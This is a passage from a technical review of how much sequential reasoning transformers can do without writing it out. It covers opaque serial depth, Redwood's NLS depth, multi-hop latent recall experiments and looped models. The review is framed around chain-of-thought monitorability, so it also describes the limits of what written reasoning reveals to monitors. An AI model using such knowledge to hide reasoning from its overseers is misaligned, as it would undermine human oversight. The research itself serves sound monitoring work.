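| About $n$ | Any finite automaton, including the five-cup problem |
| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows assume idealized attention and a slightly modified normalization.

Short chains of written tokens add little power because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain at once. If each token has two possible values, there are about a million possible chains of 20 tokens. For each one, the circuit can check in parallel whether each token is the one the model would have written at that point. A logarithmic number of extra layers adds more power than the same number of written tokens, because a layer passes on a whole vector at every position, while a written token passes on only a few bits.

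These theorems concern problems that a model must solve for every input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to average accuracy. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. Replacing a finished chain with filler that doesn't depend on its content limits the model's accuracy to this ceiling, however the model was trained. For the group of 60 rearrangements that Merrill and Sabharwal used, the ceiling for long inputs is chance, or 1.7%, provided that $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ. Small transformers trained to write out the running result solved this task at every length tested, up to 128, and fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

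Erasing open reasoning models' chains of thought also lowered their scores on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop doesn't prove that a single pass couldn't solve the problems, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on them. Part of the drop may come from removing an answer that the chain had already stated. When Jiashu He and colleagues kept only the beginning of each chain, accuracy depended on how often that part contained the answer.

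### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that, unlike asymptotic theorems, gives a number for a particular model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can perform without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. If written tokens count as interpretable, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

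The three Google DeepMind researchers define this depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. A gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps, because gates can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

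| Part | Operations | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The same method gives these figures for the Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
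| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Most of these steps are not reasoning steps in the ordinary sense. In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers contributes 169 steps. Of those 169, 82 come from normalization, and much of the rest comes from adding up long lists of numbers. A chain through the whole model contains only 26 successive attention operations. Doubling the text length adds only eight steps.

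Other architectures can differ far more. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the width and $T$ the number of tokens:

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that feeds its final vector back for $K$ steps instead of writing tokens | $K L(\log T + \log D)$ |
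| Model with a persistent memory of uninterpretable vectors | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

With 1,000 steps of the third kind, Gemma 3 1B would have a bound of about 4.5 million. Text diffusion models, which revise a whole text repeatedly, have the depth of a single pass if each draft counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a lower depth for a mixture-of-experts model than for Gemma 3 12B, but the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

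### Redwood Research's counting rules

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a variant called NLS depth, which it wants AI companies to disclose. It differs from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure first in what counts as an interpretable step. They leave this choice to the user and suggest tests, such as whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone. Under Redwood's rules, written tokens can count even if reinforcement learning makes them illegible. The model must have first learned to produce them by imitating human-readable material, and later training must not repurpose them as a code for another kind of data. This makes it possible to calculate NLS depth before training, but a low figure doesn't guarantee a readable chain of thought.

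The second difference is that Redwood counts any function that turns two 32-bit values into one as a gate, with a cap of $10^{26}$ gates. Under this rule, the nine-step network above needs only one gate, because it turns one number into another. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood merges successive operations, packs two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value and runs normalization alongside other work. This gives a bound of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 for the same model, so figures are comparable only when they use the same rules.

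Some comparisons of NLS depth are still misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long iterative procedure that rescales a table of 16 numbers. These procedures add 12,200 steps but use no learned weights, and Redwood regards this as a flaw in its definition of NLS depth.

Depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If this continues, Redwood expects NLS depth to double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. There is less public evidence about closed models. Redwood quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood thinks it is possible that Astra is two or three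 times as deep as the models just before it.

### What a bound implies about hidden reasoning

If a task needs more serial steps than one forward pass can perform, a model that solves it must carry intermediate results through the tokens it writes. This is the main architectural reason to expect long plans to leave traces in a chain of thought. It doesn't apply to reasoning short enough for a single pass, or to many short computations run in parallel. It also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the traces, since the theorems of Jiashu He and colleagues hold even for chains that no human can read.

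A high bound doesn't show that a model reasons at length in secret. The 20 blocks that each add $0.05h$ to a single number $h$ contain 40 steps, counting one multiplication and one addition per block, but the whole network only multiplies its input by about 2.65, which takes one step. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally intractable for a real model, so published figures can be far above the true minimum. Csordás and colleagues found that the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B work largely independently, but a layer-by-layer count would still add up all 80 layers as if each depended on the one before.

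## How many sequential steps do trained models take before answering?

A transformer's architecture allows far longer chains of computation than anyone has traced in a trained model. To find out how long the chains actually are, researchers choose tasks that need several steps, then either trace the steps inside the model or test how many it can complete without writing any of them out.

### Two steps that one head can't combine

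The best-understood chain is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" comes up again, the circuit predicts "Potter". It needs attention heads in two different layers:

1. At "Potter", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and writes a label into the residual stream that means "comes after Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token with this label, finds "Potter" and raises its logit.

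Suppose the text is "Harry Potter met Harry", and the induction head gives a score of 5 to the token with the right label and 0 to the rest. After the softmax, "Potter" gets 98% of the attention. Without the previous-token head, there are no labels, so each of the four tokens gets 25%. Without the induction head, "Potter" still has its label, but nothing copies the word to the end of the text.

One head can't do both jobs because it computes each attention score from only two tokens, the one it attends from and the one it attends to (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). The score for "Potter" can depend on the word before it only if an earlier head has already added that information at the position of "Potter". Two attention layers are enough, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies the circuit in a two-layer model with one head per layer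 and no MLPs.

In larger models, many heads share each of the two jobs. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identifies three previous-token heads in the first layer of a small model. Any one of them was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens when the block is repeated. Disabling the five clearest induction heads removed 3.6% to 63.7% of this gain, depending on the model.

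Removing a group of previous-token heads should break the chain. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight of them from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, the same test lowered accuracy from 1.00% to zero, but removing random heads raised it to 2.20%, a larger change. Because the starting scores were so low, these results only weakly support the mechanism, and the main evidence for it is the argument about attention scores.

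The induction circuit shows how a model can depend on sequential steps and still tolerate the loss of most single layers. Every induction prediction needs two steps in sequence, but several heads can perform each step.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Questions that combine two facts also seem to need two steps. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first find Texas, the bridge entity, and then its capital. Researchers call each lookup a hop, and they call the reasoning latent if the model writes nothing before its answer.

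Anthropic traced this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable approximation and drew an attribution graph showing how strongly each internal feature contributes to later ones. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the bridge entity. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut contributed to the answer alongside the two-step route. Anthropic got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the example may be unusually clean.

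In an earlier study, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models on many more prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked whether mentioning the song made the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, easier to read from the residual stream. They then checked whether strengthening this internal recall brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when asked about Stevie Wonder by name. Evidence for the first hop was substantial and grew with model size, while evidence for the second was only moderate and did not grow.

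Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason in *Hopping Too Late*. They found that the model resolves the first hop in early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, and the second in later layers, at the end of the prompt. If the model identifies the bridge entity late, it may already be past the layers that store the second fact. They tested this by inserting a vector from a later layer into the stream at an earlier one and running the model from there. In some models, this repaired more than half of the wrong answers. They counted an answer as repaired if any of many combinations of layers worked, so the figure is an upper limit on what the repair could achieve in practice. It still shows that the model often had the information it needed but too few suitable layers left to use it.

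This explanation doesn't account for every failure. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes work that traces some errors to conflicts between candidate entities in the higher layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive hops line up with successive layers. A shortcut like the direct link in the Dallas graph can break that alignment by making the answer readable before the bridge entity is.

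### Shortcuts and facts that don't combine

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking two hops, either because it saw the first and last entities together in training or because it guessed a common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. When the best models knew both facts separately, they combined them without writing out the intermediate step about 80% of the time if the bridge entity, which links the two facts, was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year.

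Models can't have memorized answers that depend on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. One possible reason is that a model can use a fact for the second hop only if the fact is stored after the layer where the bridge entity appears. A newly learned fact may exist only in earlier layers, while a real fact that has appeared in many contexts may be available at several depths.

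Training runs that vary only the model suggest that the ability to combine two facts before answering appears late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on a person's birth year, which they can find only by way of another person. Every model was at least 99.1% accurate on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, most were close to guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. That advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

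Training on a narrower task produces a clearer relation between steps and depth. Earlier in the same series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems. Before a model wrote its first sentence, probes could detect which quantities the solution would need. Quantities more steps away from the question became readable in later layers. A 16-layer model also solved longer problems than a wider 4-layer model with more weights. In the small arithmetic models of Csordás and colleagues, later steps also used later layers. Together, these results show that transformers can learn to use a layer or more per step if their training requires it.

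### How many hops can large models take?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the most careful measurements on large commercial models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. To answer a typical three-hop question, the model had to work out the age at which Pushkin died, which US state was that number to join the union, and what that state's flower is. It had to answer immediately, and any words before the answer counted as an error.

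Greenblatt chained unrelated real facts, so a training text was unlikely to contain both the start and the end of a chain. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The questions also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Lack of knowledge did not limit performance, because Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

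Some prompts also contained filler, which here meant counting from 1 to 300 before the answer. Accuracy was:

| Model | 2 hops (%) | 2 hops with filler (%) | 3 hops (%) | 3 hops with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9% in its best setting, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't turn off that model's reasoning and had to discard answers that included it. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that the figures were seriously overestimated.

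The drop at four hops is steeper than accumulating errors would produce. If each hop after the first succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to its actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions. It answered almost no four-hop questions correctly. It may have run out of suitable layers, but the four-hop questions also combined different types of fact, which may have made them harder.

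Models are more accurate when they can look up facts in parallel. When asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, they were right 7.3% and 36.0% of the time. This adds only one more lookup, but it can't start until the sum is ready.

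Where the facts are stored also matters. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it might need, and repeated them along with the question, it answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. A model can look up an entry in its prompt at any layer with a suitable attention head, but it can recall a fact from its weights only at the layers that store it.

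### Arithmetic without written steps

Arithmetic avoids the problem of memorized facts, since random expressions are very unlikely to appear in training data. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt generated expressions with five to seven operations, such as:

$$(77 - (-56)) - \Big(-65 - \big(\lfloor (-35 \cdot 23)/30 \rfloor \cdot (-68)\big)\Big)$$

The direct method takes five successive steps. The product is −805, division and rounding down give −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting this from −65 gives −1,901. The left bracket, 133, can be worked out at the same time as any of these, and the last subtraction gives 2,034. The models had to answer at once, with the problem shown either once or ten times:

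| Model | Shown once (%) | Shown ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 |

On several well-known sets of competition word problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% without written reasoning. Its success rate did not depend on the problems' difficulty, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 mostly easy problems from sources the model was less likely to have seen in training. On these, its success rate fell with difficulty, and it solved 45% overall, or 51% when the problem was repeated or filler was added.

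Filler and repetition add positions where the model can work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest possible chain of sequential steps. *Reading Between the Dots* found evidence of this parallel work in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Attention carried the question through the filler to the answer. Swapping the keys and values stored at the filler positions between two examples also swapped their answers, so the models had stored something there that determined the result.

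### A jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes well beyond these results. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written questions. The API reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. Four of the questions form a ladder. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and the inventor is the one who gave his name to a capital city's airport. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

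| How the question identifies the city | Lookups in the chain | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. These estimates are rough, partly because each row repeats a single question 20 or 50 times and so measures how reliably the model answers that question, not questions of that length in general. Also, most surnames have between four and ten letters, so only about seven elements are likely. Astra's 20% on the longest version is not far above what guessing would give.

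A larger test from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. The model solved all 500 arithmetic problems and 77% of 897 competition problems, apparently from Greenblatt's collection. Adding 500 filler tokens raised its score on the competition problems by 12 points. On a task that chains lookups, it made no errors up to ten hops. It solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, so answering directly can't replace written reasoning on every task.

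The cause of the jump is uncertain. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design that runs layers more than once. OpenAI puts the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which seems too small a difference to explain the jump alone. Subramani suggests that reusing layers gives the model several chances to recall facts stored in early layers, which would be a built-in version of the repair that Biran and colleagues made by hand. OpenAI instead credits greater general ability. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that lower perplexity after pretraining and some architecture changes both improve reasoning without written steps, so Astra may have benefited from both.

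### Why layer-by-layer averages miss these chains

The depth scores of Csordás and colleagues did not rise with the number of steps in a question. This seems to conflict with the evidence for chains, but there could be several explanations.

One is averaging over tokens, which Curth and colleagues suspected. If one token in a 100-token solution needs ten more layers than usual, the average rises by only 0.1 layers.

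The number of hops may also overstate the number of sequential steps. With all the tables in the prompt, a model could link each entry to the one two hops ahead, then four, then eight, as in the pairing method for tracking cups. Ten hops would then take four rounds. Nobody has shown that Astra does this, but its perfect score doesn't prove that it performs ten successive lookups.

A model may not need a chain of steps for a familiar question if it has stored the combined fact, and it may show no chain on a difficult question because it fails to answer it. Most models that researchers have examined layer by layer are open models with at most 80 layers, and much stronger models could barely answer three-hop questions in Greenblatt's tests. If a model can't complete the third hop, we have no reason to expect it to use more layers on a four-hop question.

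### How long a circuit should an interpreter expect?

When a 2025 model answers without writing out intermediate steps, it probably chains together at most two or three recalls of stored facts, each depending on the one before, often alongside a shortcut to the answer. The estimate for Astra is four or five. Arithmetic and lookups in the prompt can involve more operations, but a model may do many of them in parallel.

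Answering a question takes more sequential layers than the question has factual hops. The model has to combine the tokens of a name before the first hop, attention may have to move the result to another position between hops, and the last layers must turn the final result into a word. Many heads or layers can also share one step, so removing them one at a time may miss a circuit that would show up after removing the whole group or replacing the intermediate result, as Anthropic did with Texas.

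## Do models that reuse the same layers refine an answer or carry out new steps?

Looped transformers, which run a single block many times, are a way to test what separate layers contribute. If the layers of an ordinary model mostly repeat one operation, a looped model should perform nearly as well as a model with many different blocks. It should perform much worse if each layer does something different. In ResNets, sharing blocks made performance moderately worse.

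A model that successfully reuses the same layers could be refining one answer or carrying out a new step on each pass. Newton's method, for example, repeats one calculation to get closer to a single number, while a walker who follows signposts from village to village repeats one action but reaches a new place each time.

### The loop with and without the input

In the simplest design, each pass through the block receives only the result of the previous pass:

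$$h^{(t)} = F\big(h^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad h^{(0)} = e$$

Here $t$ counts the passes, or loops, $F$ is the whole block with its residual connections, and $e$ holds the vectors for the input tokens. Other designs give the block the input again on every pass, which is known as input injection or re-injection:

$$h^{(t)} = F\big(h^{(t-1)}, e\big)$$

Suppose the block halves a single number, so $F(h) = 0.5h$. Repeating it shrinks every input towards 0, so the value it settles to doesn't depend on the input. If the block also adds the input $e$ at each step, so $F(h, e) = 0.5h + e$, the value it settles to depends on $e$ but not on the starting value. With an input of 3, the loop approaches 6 from any starting value. Starting at 0 gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and starting at 10 gives 8, 7 and 6.5.

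Blayney and colleagues tested this with untrained 12-layer blocks. The vectors settled under most kinds of normalization with re-injection, but none of the designs was stable without it. They also measured the linear part of the loop in three ordinary models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. In the long run, each pass roughly halved the differences between starting points, so ten such passes would leave about a thousandth of the original difference. This calculation ignores the nonlinear part of the block.

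The idea of reusing layers is older than current language models. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied the same layer repeatedly and learned when to stop. ALBERT, a 2019 variant of BERT, used the same weights in every layer to reduce the number of parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that interest in reusing weights faded as models grew, then returned as a way to save memory.

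### Equal weights or equal computation?

One can compare a looped model with the same block run once, which has equally many weights, or with a stack of separate layers of the same total depth, which needs about as much computation. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, made both comparisons. On three artificial tasks, small networks had these accuracies:

| Task | Layer steps | One layer, run once (%) | One layer, looped (%) | Separate layers (%) |
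|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 12 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Following 32 links through a string of letters | 6 | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| School mathematics in symbols | 8 | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

A single repeated layer matched the separate layers almost exactly, so these tasks need depth but hardly any variety between layers. The network followed 32 links in six passes, so it can't have followed one link per pass. Combining links in pairs, as in the method for tracking cups, would take five rounds.

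For language, Saunshi and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. They tested them on questions about facts, mathematical word problems, and short puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?":

| Model | Perplexity | Facts (%) | Word problems (%) | Puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
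| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping improved every score when the models compared had the same number of weights. When they used the same amount of computation, looping worsened perplexity and factual recall, helped with the puzzles, and had mixed results on word problems. This fits the idea that separate layers are useful mainly as storage. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their review, *Looped Transformers*, that benefits at a fixed number of weights don't necessarily extend to a fixed depth.

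Another experiment suggests how much a model's layers need to differ. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pulled the weights of each four-layer block towards those of the next. The cosine similarity between matching weights reached about 0.98. Perplexity was 7.38, as good as without the penalty, and accuracy on word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by a fifth of their length. These small differences seem to matter a great deal, since perplexity was 8.79 when the blocks were identical.

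### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), was the first large test of re-injection in a language model. It has two ordinary layers, then a core of four layers that loops, then two more ordinary layers. The core starts from random numbers and receives the output of the first two layers on every loop. With 32 loops, a forward pass runs 132 layers, counting repeats.

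After training on 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10.2% of GSM8K problems with written reasoning, compared with 2.2% for a version trained to run the core only once. The two have the same number of weights, but Huginn takes about 16 times as many layer steps. After 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 42.1% when it ran the core 32 times and none when it ran the core once, so its later learning depended on the repetition.

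Huginn does less well when judged by the computation used to train it. Training it took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. It scored roughly as well as the first OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that took about two thirds as much computation in total to train. Huginn was much better at mathematics, but Geiping and colleagues had chosen training data rich in mathematics and code.

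Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, loops its entire stack of layers four times without re-injecting the input. Zhu and colleagues trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens and found that they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Looping reduces the number of parameters needed but not the computation, since four passes through these models take roughly as much computation as one pass through models with 5.6 and 10.4 billion parameters. In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were better at combining facts.

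*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop also adds the time of a full pass through the block, and that standard implementations use more memory because they store separate keys and values for every loop. Huginn can avoid much of this storage. When Geiping and colleagues kept keys and values for only four loops at a time, its score on a conversation test did not fall.

Ouro can stop early by means of an exit gate, which estimates after each loop the probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The probability of reaching loop $t$ and then stopping is

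$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1-\lambda_j)$$

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the four exit probabilities are 10%, 27%, 38% and 25%. The model stops once their running total passes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it stops here after loop 3.

Left to itself, training would push all the probability onto the last loop. Later loops predict better at first, so they receive more of the training signal and improve further. Zhu and colleagues therefore reward the gate for spreading its probability over the loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue with a target probability of

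$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(I - 0.005)}}$$

where $I$ is the latest loop's reduction in loss, or zero if the loss rose. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. No improvement gives 0.44, the lowest possible value, so the gate never learns to be certain about stopping.

### More loops than in training

A model that has learned a repeatable procedure might keep improving with more loops than it used in training. Le and colleagues stress that a gain from extra loops counts as extrapolation only if the number of loops lies outside the training range. Huginn trained with a random number of loops that averaged about 32. By the published formula, roughly one training step in twenty used more than 64, so good results at 64 loops are not extrapolation.

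Ouro, which was always trained with four loops, gets worse when run with more. Blayney and colleagues link this to stability. They followed four looped models for 128 passes, and only Ouro kept drifting. They then trained small models with up to 16 loops, controlling how much of the old vector each pass carried over. A model that carried over a quarter kept the same perplexity far beyond 16 loops, while one that carried over everything got worse.

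Stability keeps extra loops from harming a model, but once the vectors stop changing from one pass to the next, further passes can't carry out new steps. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether this settling helps or restricts reasoning.

Looped models can solve longer problems than those they were trained on, but not reliably. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that loop three layers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then tested them on 20 to 60 digits. Some training runs solved much longer sums, while others with similar accuracy on short sums failed soon after 20 digits. When the number of loops matched the number of digits, accuracy on long sums had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between runs. An ordinary 60-layer transformer failed consistently, so its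 standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

Randomly varying the number of loops by up to five during training made the runs more alike and the predictions steadier from loop to loop. Accuracy also improved, but fell again when the number varied by up to ten. Kuo and colleagues warn that random loop counts can stabilize a procedure that doesn't extrapolate. Their main accuracy measure also uses the correct answer to pick the best loop for each problem, so it shows whether the model produces the right answer at any loop, not whether it can stop at the right loop on its own.

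### A four-step lookup

Suppose a prompt lists the managers in a company. Anna reports to Ben, Ben to Cara, Cara to Dev and Dev to Eve. The question is who is four levels above Anna. A looped model might reach the answer in either of these ways:

| After loop | Refining one answer | Carrying out steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eve, 30% | Ben |
| 2 | Eve, 60% | Cara |
| 3 | Eve, 85% | Dev |
| 4 | Eve, 97% | Eve |

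Both models answer correctly after four loops, so final accuracy can't distinguish them. The share of ordinary text on which the predictions from loops 3 and 4 already match can't distinguish them either, because few words in ordinary text require a four-step lookup.

Probes can distinguish refinement from new steps if we know every intermediate answer. In the model that carries out steps, they should detect Ben, Cara and Dev in order, but detecting these names doesn't prove that the model uses them.

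To test this, we can copy the vectors after loop 2 into a run on a second prompt, in which Cara reports to Finn and Finn to Gus. A model that carries out steps has reached Cara by then, so it should continue to Gus. A model that refines one answer should keep Eve, the first prompt's answer, or return to the second prompt's own answer. The two prompts must list different managers, because if they differed only in the starting person, both kinds of model could give the first prompt's answer, one by finishing the lookup and the other by keeping a nearly finished answer.

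Questions that require more steps provide a further test. A model that takes one step per loop needs more loops to answer them, and if it has loops left over, it must either stop at the answer or go past it. But a model that combines links in pairs would need only two loops for four steps, so the number of loops alone is a poor guide to whether a model is carrying out new steps.

### What loops do in language models

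Blayney and colleagues found that the vectors in Huginn and the other stable models settle into a cycle. Each layer in the block approaches its own fixed point, so every pass eventually goes through the same sequence of states. In a block of three layers, a number might go from 1 to 3, then to 2, then back to 1. Every layer makes a substantial update but the full pass changes nothing, so a large update doesn't show that a layer is bringing the model closer to its answer.

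Most tokens in Huginn converge like this, and Geiping and colleagues found that different random starting points led to similar trajectories, as one would expect from a procedure that solves for an answer determined by the input. They also saw exceptions. The state circled in a repeating orbit at the token "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. It drifted steadily in one direction at the word "wrong" in another prompt, and this drift could serve to count loops. Blayney and colleagues found that such exceptions are rare.

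How quickly a model converges doesn't seem to measure how many reasoning steps a question needs. When Geiping and colleagues ended the loop for each token once its predictions had nearly stopped changing, questions about moral scenarios took on average 3.5 more loops than questions about high-school mathematics.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, looked at what the states contain. Their lens measures how a small change to the stream at one point affects it at a later point and averages this over many texts. The resulting matrix $J$ carries a vector forward before the model's output step turns it into words:

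$$\text{JacobianLens}(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J h)$$

The ordinary logit lens is enough to read Ouro's prediction at the end of each loop, because training makes the model predict the next token there. After the third loop, the top word already matched the final one for 92% of tokens. The exit gate gave the four loops average probabilities of 3%, 14%, 34% and 49%. Wang and Reid take these probabilities as independent support for the view that Ouro has mostly converged by loop 3. But the gate gives almost half its probability to the fourth loop, which changes the top word for only 8% of tokens. The gate's training target may partly explain why it favors such a late exit.

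On some prompts, the model did more than refine an answer. For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranked first from the end of loop 1. For the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the middle layers of loop 1 contained only words such as "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in loop 2, although the prompt never mentions it, so the model had evidently computed an intermediate result that it could then use. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of loop 2 already pointed to "eighty", but the full answer settled only in loop 4.

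Ouro and Huginn keep such results available in different ways. In Ouro, the lens could follow "Italy" within a loop but not from one loop into the next. Each loop turns its results into a prediction, and the next loop builds the concept up again. Wang and Reid had to intervene in every remaining loop to change the concept. In Huginn, for a question about the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by loop 2 or 3 and stayed readable through the last of the 16 loops. Reading it throughout took a series of lenses, because each lens worked only in the one or two loops before the point it was fitted to.

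However, Huginn's state doesn't hold the answer for long without the re-injected input. When Wang and Reid stopped re-injecting the input from loop 8 onward, the answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to about chance. When they instead switched to the input of a prompt that differed by one word, the final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when only the last four of the 16 loops received the new input. Since four loops are enough to work out these answers, most of the 16 can't be steps in one long calculation.

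This agrees with *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which found little evidence that Huginn works through arithmetic in readable steps. Even with more loops, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K without written reasoning stayed well below its accuracy with it. The paper used the logit lens and a similar method that applies Huginn's last layers, so it could have missed steps that a trained probe would find.

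### What loops do when every step is known

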